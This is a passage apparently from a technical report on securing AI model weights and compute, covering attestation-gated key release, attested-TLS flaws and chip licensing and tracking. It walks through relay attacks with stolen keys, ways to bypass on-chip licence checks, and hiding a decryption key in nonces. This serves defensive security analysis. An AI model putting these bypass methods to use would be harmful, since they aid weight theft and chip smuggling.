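The damage depends on which key leaked. If the key is bound to one firmware version, the attacker can forge reports for that version and older ones, and the verifier can reject those reports by requiring an update. This works if the attacker used a software flaw that the update fixes, but not if the attacker can attach the interposer again to extract the new key. If the root secret leaked, updates do not help, because the secret cannot be replaced after the chip leaves the factory.

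An attacker can get such a key without breaking into the AI company, from any genuine processor of the right model, even one bought second-hand, if the verifier accepts every chip the maker has certified. *TEE Anchor* considers an attacker who has a machine to experiment on but can't touch the target organisation's machines. It proposes a second endorsement, from the organisation that runs the machine being verified. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of individual processors known to be in secure places, and say that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists. Companies that own their clusters can easily make one, because they know which chips they bought.

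A list doesn't protect against someone who can get at a listed machine. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which concerns audits of software that its developer wants to keep secret, recommends that a neutral third party host the hardware to keep it away from anyone with a reason to cheat. It considers big cloud providers natural candidates, partly because they keep outsiders away from their buildings. For weights the choice is less clear, since the developer has the strongest reason to guard them and using a cloud provider adds people who could be bribed or coerced. Either way, the company has to verify the hardware's signatures, control who can open the server, and check that nothing has been added to the hardware.

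## Releasing the weights' decryption key only to a verified machine

A stored checkpoint may take up terabytes, but the key that decrypts it is usually 32 bytes long. A thief who copies only the encrypted file cannot read the weights, so their safety depends on who receives the key. In attestation-gated key release, the key management service sends the key only to a machine that has proved, with a report signed by its chip, that it is genuine and runs approved software.

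### From the request to the decrypted weights

Suppose two people have approved a diagnostic program that will read the checkpoint on node 212. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's administrators can't read. The key that decrypts the checkpoint is *W*.

1. The program asks the key management service for *W*.
2. The service sends a nonce *N*.
3. The program generates a new key pair for this request, the transport key. The private half stays in protected memory. Call the public half *T*.
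4. The program asks the processor for a report containing Hash(*N* ‖ *T*). The processor signs it together with its measurements and firmware versions.
5. The program sends the service the report, the chip's certificates and *T*.
6. The service checks the report, recomputes the hash from its own *N* and the *T* it has received, and looks up whether its policy lets this software read this checkpoint.
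7. The service sends Enc(*T*: *W*), the checkpoint's key encrypted with the transport key.
8. The program decrypts *W*, fetches the encrypted checkpoint from ordinary storage and decrypts it in protected memory.

The host carries all these messages and can record them, but *W* crosses its network only in encrypted form, and the private half of the transport key never leaves the virtual machine. The accelerators need their own reports, made with the same nonce, before the program passes them any weights.

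The program should also check the weights. Anyone can encrypt data with the program's public key, so an attacker on the host could send it a different decryption key along with a tampered checkpoint. A program that knows the approved checkpoint's hash can detect the swap.

In practice, several organisations share the work. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a model owner who runs a model on machines that somebody else operates. The table shows how the document divides the work, along with what each party has to take on trust.

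| Party | What it does | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Builds and signs the virtual machine's image, encrypts the weights, writes the release policy | The chipmakers, the verifier and its own image |
| Operator of the machines | Sets up the firmware and host software, starts the virtual machine | That a guest it can't inspect will not misuse its servers |
| Verifier | Sends the nonce, compares the reports with the expected values | The chipmakers' root certificates, and whoever signs the expected values |
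| Key service | Checks who is asking and what the verifier found, then releases the key | The verifier's result |
| Program in the virtual machine | Creates the transport key, decrypts the weights | The chip and its source of random numbers |

Nobody has to trust the operator with the key, although the operator can always switch the machine off. Everybody has to trust the chipmakers.

The Internet Engineering Task Force's RFC 9334 (2023) gave these roles their usual names. The machine is the attester, the key service is the relying party, and the signed report is evidence. In the RFC's background-check model, the relying party sends the evidence to the verifier and waits for an answer. In its passport model, the attester sends the evidence to the verifier first, receives a signed result and presents it to relying parties until it expires. The passport model puts less load on the verifier,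 but the key service may then rely on the machine's state an hour earlier. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for a fresh nonce before each key release and for the system to refuse the key if any part of the evidence fails to match.

### A fresh report from the wrong machine

The transport key is easy to leave out. Suppose the report contains only the nonce, and the service sends *W* over whichever encrypted connection the report arrived on. An attacker with an ordinary computer, who can also reach node 212 over the network, can then do the following:

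1. The attacker connects to the key service and claims to be node 212.
2. The service sends the nonce *N*.
3. The attacker forwards *N* to node 212 and asks for a report.
4. Node 212 returns a genuine report containing *N*.
5. The attacker passes the report on. The service finds it fresh, correctly signed and full of the expected measurements, and sends *W* down the attacker's connection.

This is the same relay as in the company wiki example, with a chip in place of the engineer's laptop. Node 212 produces the report because reports are not secret and machines produce them for anyone entitled to request them.

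If the report covers the public transport key *T*, the attacker can still forward the report, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the service's reply. If the attacker replaces *T* with their own public key, the hash changes and the service rejects the report. The other fix is to include a value from the encrypted connection in the report. The attacker has one connection to the service and another to node 212, so the values won't match.

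Both repairs depend on the software that fills in the field. On AMD's processors, the virtual machine sets this field of the report, and the chip signs it without interpreting it. An attacker who can run code inside the virtual machine, or make the approved program report a key supplied from outside, can therefore get a genuine report for their own key.

Encrypting to *T* also makes replaying an old report mostly useless, because the copy of *W* it yields can be decrypted only with a private key that was deleted long ago. The nonce is still necessary, because an attacker may have extracted an old private key through a flaw that the owner has since fixed.

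### Attested TLS and the flaws of 2026

Many systems send secrets over TLS without a separate transport key, so they have to show that the other end of the connection is inside the verified machine. Protocols for this are called attested TLS. *TEE Anchor* distinguishes weak versions, which put only a nonce in the attestation report, from robust ones, which include something like the server's certificate. In RA-TLS, an early robust design, the protected program creates its own TLS key pair and obtains a report that identifies the public key.

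Using one long-lived key for this has a drawback. If an attacker obtains a copy of node 212's private TLS key, the relay works again:

1. The key service tries to connect to node 212, and the attacker redirects the connection to another computer. The service sends a nonce and its half of the key exchange, *g*^*x*.
2. The attacker picks a secret *y*, returns *g*^*y* and signs the opening messages with the stolen key.
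3. The attacker forwards the nonce to node 212, which returns a fresh report naming its public key.
4. The service sees that the report names the same public key that signed the opening messages. It sends *W*, encrypted with a key derived from *g*^*xy*, which the attacker can compute.

Everything in the report is true, since node 212 does own that key, but it no longer has the only copy.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in the draft *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, used ProVerif to examine seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection during the TLS handshake, using nonces, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or combinations of these. None tied the report to the keys that later encrypt the application's data. They argue that the tie has to include the secret shared by the two ends of the connection.

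The affected products included Cocos AI, Privasys and Contrast, which is made by the German company Edgeless Systems. The first flaw, CVE-2026-33697, scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and several later ones scored above 9. The researchers reported the flaw to the first vendor in October 2025 and published in March 2026. In July an IETF draft with the same weakness was withdrawn, and in September Privasys began performing attestation after the connection is set up. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's AI service as vulnerable that month.

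SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* identifies the Meta service as Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses. Meta's first design tied its reports only to a random number from TLS. According to Sardar (2026), that design passed an extensive review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which did not use formal methods. Meta's revised specification uses a separate nonce and the server's public key, one of the seven combinations that failed.

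How much this matters depends on how easily the private TLS key can leak. *TEE Anchor* argues that, under its assumptions, only a physical attack could extract it. Sardar and colleagues describe easier ways to obtain it. Two virtual machines copied from the same saved state may generate the same key, and a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors made some random-number instructions return poor values while signalling success. Their comparison with hardware attacks is less convincing. They note that the flaw they reported received a severity score of 7.5 while TEE.fail received none, but TEE.fail has no score mainly because the chipmakers treat physical attacks as out of scope.

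Making a new transport key for each request limits the damage, because an attacker has to steal the key in the short time before the service uses it. A stolen attestation key defeats this design as well.

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is working on this problem but has not yet published a standard. One proposal, outlined by Usama and Tiru (2026), requires no changes to TLS. The client and server first set up an ordinary TLS connection. The client then sends a request, and the server replies with its certificate, a signature, a MAC and the attestation evidence, all tied to that connection. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*, a July draft by Sheffer et al. (2026), instead keeps attestation in the setup phase and adds a later round for repeating it. Sardar and colleagues argue that the later round may stop relay attacks, in which case attestation during setup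 only adds complexity.

A practical objection to waiting is that an application might use the connection before the attestation has succeeded. According to the meeting notes in IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asked how to prevent this. If a program sends its secret even slightly too early, a failed check can no longer protect that secret.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied the H100) addresses this with TLSLatch, which holds back the client's outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. The attestation report covers *g*^*y*, the server's half of the key exchange for the current connection. An attacker with a stolen certificate key can still choose their own *y*, but can't get a genuine report for it. The applications and the TLS software need no changes. In tests on a server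 with a Chinese-designed Hygon processor, one-kilobyte requests finished 57 to 66% faster than with a common alternative that wraps one TLS connection inside another.

TLSLatch does not stop an attacker who has both the service's certificate key and a protected machine that the client's policy accepts. Such a machine is easy to get if the policy accepts any genuine chip, so the list of known chips that a company can keep for its own clusters is useful here too.

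### Key release in existing systems

Amazon's key management service can release keys to Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines with no storage or outside network connection of their own. The key's owner writes the expected measurements into the key's access policy. When an enclave requests decryption, the service checks the enclave's report and returns the result encrypted to the public key in that report, much as in steps 6 and 7. This keeps out other customers and an intruder on the machine that hosts the enclave. But Amazon's virtualisation layer signs the report and Amazon's service checks it, so a model owner who distrusts Amazon itself gains little protection.

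AI companies have used these techniques mostly to protect users' data. Gu and colleagues describe Alibaba Cloud's confidential model service, in which a gateway terminates the customer's TLS connection. The customer's program therefore agrees a separate key with the protected virtual machine and encrypts each prompt so that the gateway can't read it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute relies on Apple's own chips, measured boot and public scrutiny of the software. Both designs are meant to show users that the operator can't read their requests.

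Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE introduced in September 2026. The standard is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, such as a government-controlled cloud. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says it "protects the model from the customer". A contract can forbid the customer to copy the weights, but developers previously had few technical means to enforce it.

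The developer signs a set of conditions and ships the weights encrypted. The customer's machine then goes through much the same exchange as node 212, and a key broker checks the evidence, which must include evidence from the accelerator if the conditions require it. The broker seals the decryption key to that one launch of the software. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions are no longer met.

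OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and separately on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft and Google. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in the public test suite pass, but they test the logic against artificial root certificates and skip the accelerator's cryptographic checks. Before relying on the standard, a developer has to test it on the customer's machines. OPAQUE also acknowledges that its checks can't detect a stolen device key.

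Other companies sell similar protection. Corvex (2026) says that its private transport key never exists outside the accelerator's protected memory, so the weights are never readable in the server's main memory. Its key exchange is designed so that someone who records the encrypted key today can't decrypt it later with a quantum computer. Corvex's co-founder calls the resulting protection "a certainty", which is too strong because researchers have already passed NVIDIA's attestation with no protection running.

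### What the protection costs

Key release is worthwhile only if the weights stay protected after decryption, and that protection causes most of the overhead. Asad and Grunseid trace the large slowdowns that some standard settings cause on Blackwell accelerators to the commands the processor sends to the accelerator. Under this protection, each command travels over an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. Their test program sent about 181 commands per output step, and each step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. Bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

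Loading the weights is also slower, because encrypted transfers to an accelerator run at about 10 gigabytes a second and don't speed up with more processor threads. At that rate, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on one B200, a Blackwell chip, would take at least 18 seconds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes.

Loading time matters little for a server that keeps one model loaded for days. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an H100 that kept swapping between three models of 16 to 27 gigabytes. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential computing, so turning it on cut throughput by roughly 31 to 41%. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the H100 finished about half of the requests in time with confidential computing and 70% without it. For an H100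 that did not swap models, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8%, which shrank as inputs and batches grew.

Chrapek and colleagues also considered homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it and so would remove the need to trust the chip. It can be 10,000 times slower, and they conclude that hardware protection is currently the only practical choice for large language models.

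### The dispute over cloud staff

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Microsoft joined the other two in late 2025, critics argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own ASL-3 security standard, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. A senior executive at one of these companies could send such a team to a machine with Claude's weights in its memory, and the critics thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract them.

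Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. Another employee said the standard did not cover the scenario because it excluded sophisticated insiders, and he counted cloud staff with access as insiders. He also thought such an attack was unlikely.

The argument then moved to who counts as such an insider, since people with access to "systems that process model weights" could include a cloud company's technicians and managers. The critics replied that nearly everyone they had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees. The Anthropic employee said he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. Most cloud managers have none, so under his definition the promise did cover the critics' espionage team. The employee was not persuaded by the critics, but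 said he would press for clearer wording.

The critics read the text more accurately, because the standard listed "internal employees" among the attackers and didn't mention a partner's staff. Anthropic's view of the odds is also reasonable, since the main critic himself put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. But the standard named types of attacker without regard to how likely they were to try.

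A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon's Nitro system gives no employee, however senior, a way to read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in it. Critics worried about someone opening the server, and noted that Anthropic's paper on confidential inference listed precautions that ordinary data centres did not yet take.

Key release would help against part of this threat. If the key service belongs to Anthropic and runs outside the cloud, the cloud's administrators can't start a second copy of the model on a machine they have prepared. The service would refuse any chip not on its list and record every request. An administrator who controls the host's software couldn't read the weights in memory either. But some flaws let attackers bypass these protections using only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to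 bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports one that let a malicious host forge AMD's attestation reports until AMD issued firmware updates. A technician who can attach an interposer to a listed machine also remains a threat.

Some cloud companies now offer to give up part of their access. In October 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, announced that customers could keep encryption keys in their own systems, require attestation before releasing a secret, and approve each time its support staff access their machines. It was still planning protection for data in use across processors, accelerators and NVLink, starting with NVIDIA's Rubin hardware. Without that protection, the customer controls when the weights are decrypted, but they are readable in memory afterwards.

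### Approved software that leaks, and weight enclaves

The key service releases *W* to any program whose measurements are on its list, even one that leaks the weights. If an engineer adds a hidden copying function to the diagnostic program and gets the new version approved, that version will pass attestation. The list of approved measurements therefore needs the same two-person approval as the accelerators' firmware lists.

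Attestation doesn't restrict what an approved program sends out, and even a correct program may have features that reveal more than ordinary answers do. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an individual IETF proposal, would complement attestation by limiting privileged requests for weights or a model's internal scores. An insider might otherwise repeat or combine such requests to obtain a useful copy of the model.

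The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes weight enclaves, isolated zones for every system that needs direct access to the most capable models. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals all take place in an enclave, while researchers' other experiments, including those run by AI models, stay outside. Keeping the software in an enclave to a minimum leaves less code to check before it goes on the approved list. The accelerators should receive the weights encrypted, decrypt them only on the chip and encrypt them again before the host can access them. Organisations should also test a sample of new accelerators to check that they block the host and reject unsigned code.

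To stop a leak that gets past these checks, the draft relies on a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclave. It gives no figure because the limit depends on the model's size. Copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint would take about six months at one megabit a second, compared with 27 minutes at 10 gigabits. The one-megabit connection could still carry roughly 31,000 tokens of text a second, assuming four bytes per token, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a public service with millions of users. The draft suggests ways to reduce the data that has to leave, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers or sending out only summaries of results. It also acknowledges that the method works only while the model is much larger than the output it has to produce.

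The limit affects training most. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and anything too large for the connection has to travel between buildings on encrypted disks. A company that trains one model across several sites constantly exchanges updates between them, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may become infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest reinforcement learning in which the sites work separately and exchange updates by courier once a day.

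## Chips that need a signed licence to run

Key release can't protect weights that somebody has already decrypted and copied, but the thief still needs accelerators to run the stolen model, and thousands of them to train a stronger one. Under a proposal called offline licensing, an AI chip would work only while it had a valid licence, so stolen or smuggled chips would soon stop working. The licence would be a short message signed by an outside body such as a regulator.

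### The owner as the suspect

In remote attestation, a server sends a nonce and the chip signs it. Offline licensing reverses the roles, making the chip the verifier and an outside authoriser the prover. In its purest form, the chip sends the nonce and will not compute until the authoriser signs it.

The licence scheme has to guard against the chip's owner, who also carries the messages between the chip and the licence issuer. The owner can save old licences and present them again, or cut the chip off from the network. Dolev and Yao's attacker can do all this too, but the owner also has physical possession of the chip, which is the verifier, and can spend years trying to defeat it.

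Licences have to expire because an authoriser can't reliably send an "off" command to a chip that may be offline in an unknown place. If no new licence arrives, the chip stops by itself.

### A firmware design with rising licence numbers

Two reports, one of them from RAND, outlined offline licensing in January 2024. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, then worked out the first detailed version, which a chipmaker could install on existing chips as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file:

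*s* = Sign(*sk*, device ID, licence ID, clock cycles)

Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz. The firmware handles licences as follows:

1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for a licence in permanent memory.
2. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. The device ID must be the chip's own, and the licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before.
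3. It records the licence ID and adds the clock cycles to the chip's allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it finds another licence.

In this version, the chip relies on a counter instead of sending a nonce, so a regulator can issue licences in advance, even for chips with no outside connection. The counter is safe only if the owner can't reset it. If the chip kept the counter in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory before using a licence and restore it afterwards.

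Petrie's remedy is to record used licences in fuses, which can't be reset once burned. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. With 100 bits, one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years, and a regulator might have to wait that long to stop the chip. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a request containing random data each time it starts, and that the regulator sign it. This challenge-response exchange needs no record of past licences.

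Advance licences also allow stockpiling. An owner could save several months' worth and keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator ask, before issuing more, for an attestation report showing that the chip has used its earlier licences.

The firmware is the weakest part. Secure boot stops an owner from installing altered firmware, and rollback protection stops a return to a version without licensing. But if the chipmaker ever signs a release with a flaw in the licence check, any chip that can still load that release can be run without a licence. NVIDIA made a similar mistake in 2021, when it accidentally published a test driver that removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from some graphics cards, within weeks of introducing the limit.

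### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the check from the firmware into the circuits. His design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each with its own lock:

1. The block's allowance is zero when the chip is switched on.
2. The block draws a random 128-bit nonce *N*. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them on.
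3. If the authoriser wants the chip to run, it returns Sign(*sk*, *N*) for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is part of its wiring. If the signature is valid, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one for every operation it performs. At zero, it stops.

Each block also does a small job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. To use the chip without a licence, an owner has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits around them. This favours the defender, whereas in most systems an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

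Roche's measurements of security keys and the attacks on server processors both recovered private keys, but probing the blocks would reveal only a public key, which is not secret.

### The arithmetic

Petrie estimates how likely a new nonce is to match one for which a licence already exists. He assumes a million chips whose blocks each receive two licences a day for five years, and arrives at 36 trillion licences:

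10^4 blocks × 10^6 chips × 2 × 365 × 5 ≈ 3.6 × 10^13

His footnote gives 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make only 3.6 trillion. The total of 36 trillion fits the 10,000 blocks he uses to estimate chip area. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new one matches is

3.6 × 10^13 / 3.4 × 10^38 ≈ 10^−25

A signed licence works in any block that draws the same nonce and has the same public key, so an owner could also try licences issued for other chips. Suppose an owner had collected all 36 trillion licences and could make 10,000 blocks each draw a million nonces a second. The first match would take about 30 million years on average, and it would unlock one block for one allowance.

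The chance that any two of the 36 trillion nonces coincide is higher, because any pair could match. By the formula used earlier for login challenges, it is still only about 2 × 10^−12, or one in 500 billion.

The circuit that checks signatures is the largest part of a block, with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of them, or 0.5%.

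The authoriser has much more work to do. Issuing two licences a day for each of 10 billion blocks would take about 230,000 signatures a second. A power cut would reset every allowance to zero, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 100 million signatures before it was fully working again. A private key in constant use is also harder to protect than one kept in a safe.

Sending out nonces is also awkward for a company that limits what can leave its weight enclave. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes, which is roughly right for a chip with 1,000 blocks. A cluster of 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would send 3.2 gigabytes a day. Encrypted data looks just like random numbers, so a malicious circuit could hide secrets in the nonces. Copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint this way would take over a year and a half, but a 32-byte decryption key would fit into two nonces.

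### How the owner might get around it

Petrie wants to stop a secret project with a budget of $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, so an attack that unlocks a few chips at great expense would not defeat the design. The more ambitious goal is to stop a state that attacks the chips openly.

| Attack | Petrie's main defences | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Editing circuits with an ion beam | Parts too small for most such tools; security circuits right next to working ones | Making sure that no single edit disables many blocks |
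| Glitching: disturbing the voltage, or using a laser, to make a circuit skip its check | Thousands of separate checks at random times; detectors that reset the allowance | A voltage change can reach many blocks at once |
| Biasing the random number generator until a nonce repeats | Several sources of randomness; some blocks with counters instead | One old licence would work again in every affected block |
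| Running only work that no block controls | An audit of the chip's layout | Finding every useful path on the chip |
| Adding a backdoor during design or manufacture | Audits; taking sample chips apart | A state may influence both the design and the factory |
| Stealing the authoriser's private key | Several parties needed to sign; different keys for different batches | The thief needs no access to the chips' circuits |
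| Destroying the authoriser's private key | Backups in several places | Every backup is another copy to steal |

Using thousands of blocks helps most against circuit edits. If each edit works 99.9% of the time and a failed edit ruins the chip, an attacker who has to edit 10,000 blocks succeeds on about one chip in 22,000, assuming that edits fail independently. A logical flaw in the block's design would be present in all 10,000 copies, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on the same chip.

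The basic exchange is also open to something like the relay attacks on logins, because a random nonce doesn't show which chip generated it. Somebody with 100 registered chips in one country could send in nonces from 100 smuggled chips in another, and the authoriser would sign them. The registered chips would then go without licences, so the authoriser would still control how many chips run, but not which ones or where. The firmware design avoids this because its licences name the device.

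Nonces make stockpiling harder. An owner can't get a licence for a nonce that the block hasn't drawn yet, and switching the chip off erases its allowance. But the owner of a chip that stays on could build up a large allowance if the block doesn't cap it and the authoriser signs too often.

### Blocks without random numbers or public keys

Some of Petrie's alternative blocks avoid random number generators, which are hard to check. They form the nonce from a block ID and a count of licences used. The count is stored in antifuses, memory cells that the chip can write only once, and daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 cells. Because the nonce contains the block's ID, a licence for a registered chip does not work in a smuggled one. Writing to the cells takes a high voltage from a circuit that several blocks may share. If an owner disabled that circuit, the count would stop changing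 and an old licence would remain valid, unless the block checked that the count had changed before accepting a licence.

Other blocks would replace signatures with AES-256, a shared-key cipher that should withstand quantum computers. But the chip would then contain secrets again, and the authoriser would need a database of every key. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the database would be 320 gigabytes, and a thief who copied it could license every chip.

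The simplest variant uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 secret bits into each block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each nonce picks 50 positions, and the licence must contain the bits at those positions. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 of the bits. An owner who has recorded them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new challenge and have to guess the rest. At one guess a second, trying all 2^25 combinations would take about a year.

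This estimate is too optimistic if the owner can reject a challenge and ask for another. With half the bits known, about one challenge in 2,100 requires 13 or fewer unknown bits, which leaves at most 8,192 combinations. If each new challenge and each guess takes a second, the owner would need about two hours on average. To prevent this, the block would have to keep the same challenge until it received a correct licence, even if the power went off, so it would need non-volatile memory.

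### What exists today

Both of Petrie's designs are proposals, though many of the parts exist, including secure boot, rollback protection and compact circuits for checking signatures. In 2024 he thought a chipmaker could produce a trial version of the firmware in three months and a sturdier one in six. He expected better-protected hardware to take two to four years. Chips without the new blocks would remain in use long after that.

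The closest commercial system is Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock certain functions of Intel processors, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can sell chips whose functions depend on a licence. But Intel's licences cover extra features, and a customer who cheats costs Intel some revenue. A licence for AI chips would control whether the chip works at all, and it would have to withstand attempts by smugglers, and possibly states, to bypass it.

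### Measuring distance with a timed challenge

An authoriser may also want to know where a chip is before it renews a licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe a method in which servers at known places, called landmarks, each send the chip a challenge and time the signed answer. Signals take time to travel, so a quick answer means that the chip must be close:

*d* ≤ *v* (*t* − *t*₀) / 2

Here *d* is the distance, *v* is the signal's speed, *t* is the measured time and *t*₀ is the shortest time the chip needs to compute its signature. Dividing by two accounts for the round trip.

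Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's answer after 5 milliseconds, and signing takes at least 1 millisecond. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × (5 − 1) / 2 = 400 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and assume signing takes no time, which gives a limit of 750 kilometres. The nearest point on China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

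A nonce alone can't stop someone from relaying a challenge to a distant chip, but the response time reveals the extra distance. Owners can delay answers, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden location if the timing can't rule that out.

Using several landmarks can narrow down the location, because the chip must be inside the circle around each one. Internet traffic rarely takes the straightest route, so the circles are often too large. Verifiers can sharpen the estimate by assuming typical network delays, but an owner with a private fibre line can then make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is. An error of one millisecond shifts the result by 100 kilometres. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News'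 *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from China but not to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

A stolen device key defeats this check too, because the thief can answer from a computer near the landmark while the chip runs elsewhere. An off-switch block with no secrets can't take part in location checks.

### NVIDIA's tracking tool

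NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already estimates a chip's location from the time its software takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Customers install a program on their servers that also reports temperature, power use and faults. NVIDIA says this program can only read data, not change the server's settings. The service also checks daily that each chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper, the H100's generation, gets the monitoring without those checks.

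NVIDIA introduced the tool as an option in late 2025 and, as Wccftech reported, confirmed that it had no kill switch. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, but gave no starting date. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

The requirement is a marked change for Nvidia, which had resisted proposals to put tracking devices in its hardware. The company had said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, 2026). The tool will be most useful with companies that want to show they are following the rules. A smuggler can leave it out or switch it off, so somebody has to investigate chips that stop reporting. The tool also can't show who is using a rented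 chip over the internet.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting whether advanced chips sold abroad have ended up in countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached banned users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

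By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, House and Senate leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to put the act in the final bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

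The act doesn't require timed signals. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and let it choose among several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and random visits would solve the problem.

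In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said NVIDIA's staff told him in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least country-level tracking is practical.

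The act would help to find chips but wouldn't disable them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to run advanced processors and make each chip verify its licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would bring something like offline licensing into American law.

### Who should hold the switch

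Supporters argue that a switch would make theft and smuggling much less rewarding and let governments act quickly if a new kind of AI system proved dangerous. It could also allow looser trade restrictions. The United States now bans some sales because it can't control what happens to the chips afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues think that reliable controls could reduce the need to extend bans to more countries, though they expect governments to want to be very confident in the controls before lifting existing bans.

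Opponents worry about the power this gives to whoever signs the licences. A government could use it to punish a company or put pressure on an ally whose hospitals and banks depend on the chips. An attacker who blocked the licensing service could halt computing in many countries. Longer licences would give owners more time to restore the connection, but they would also delay a shutdown in an emergency.

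Foreign buyers may not trust the chips either. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reports that Chinese authorities have already accused NVIDIA of building backdoors and kill switches into its chips, which the company denies. If an American agency did hold such a switch, customers would have a good reason to buy from suppliers outside the system, whose chips would need no licence.

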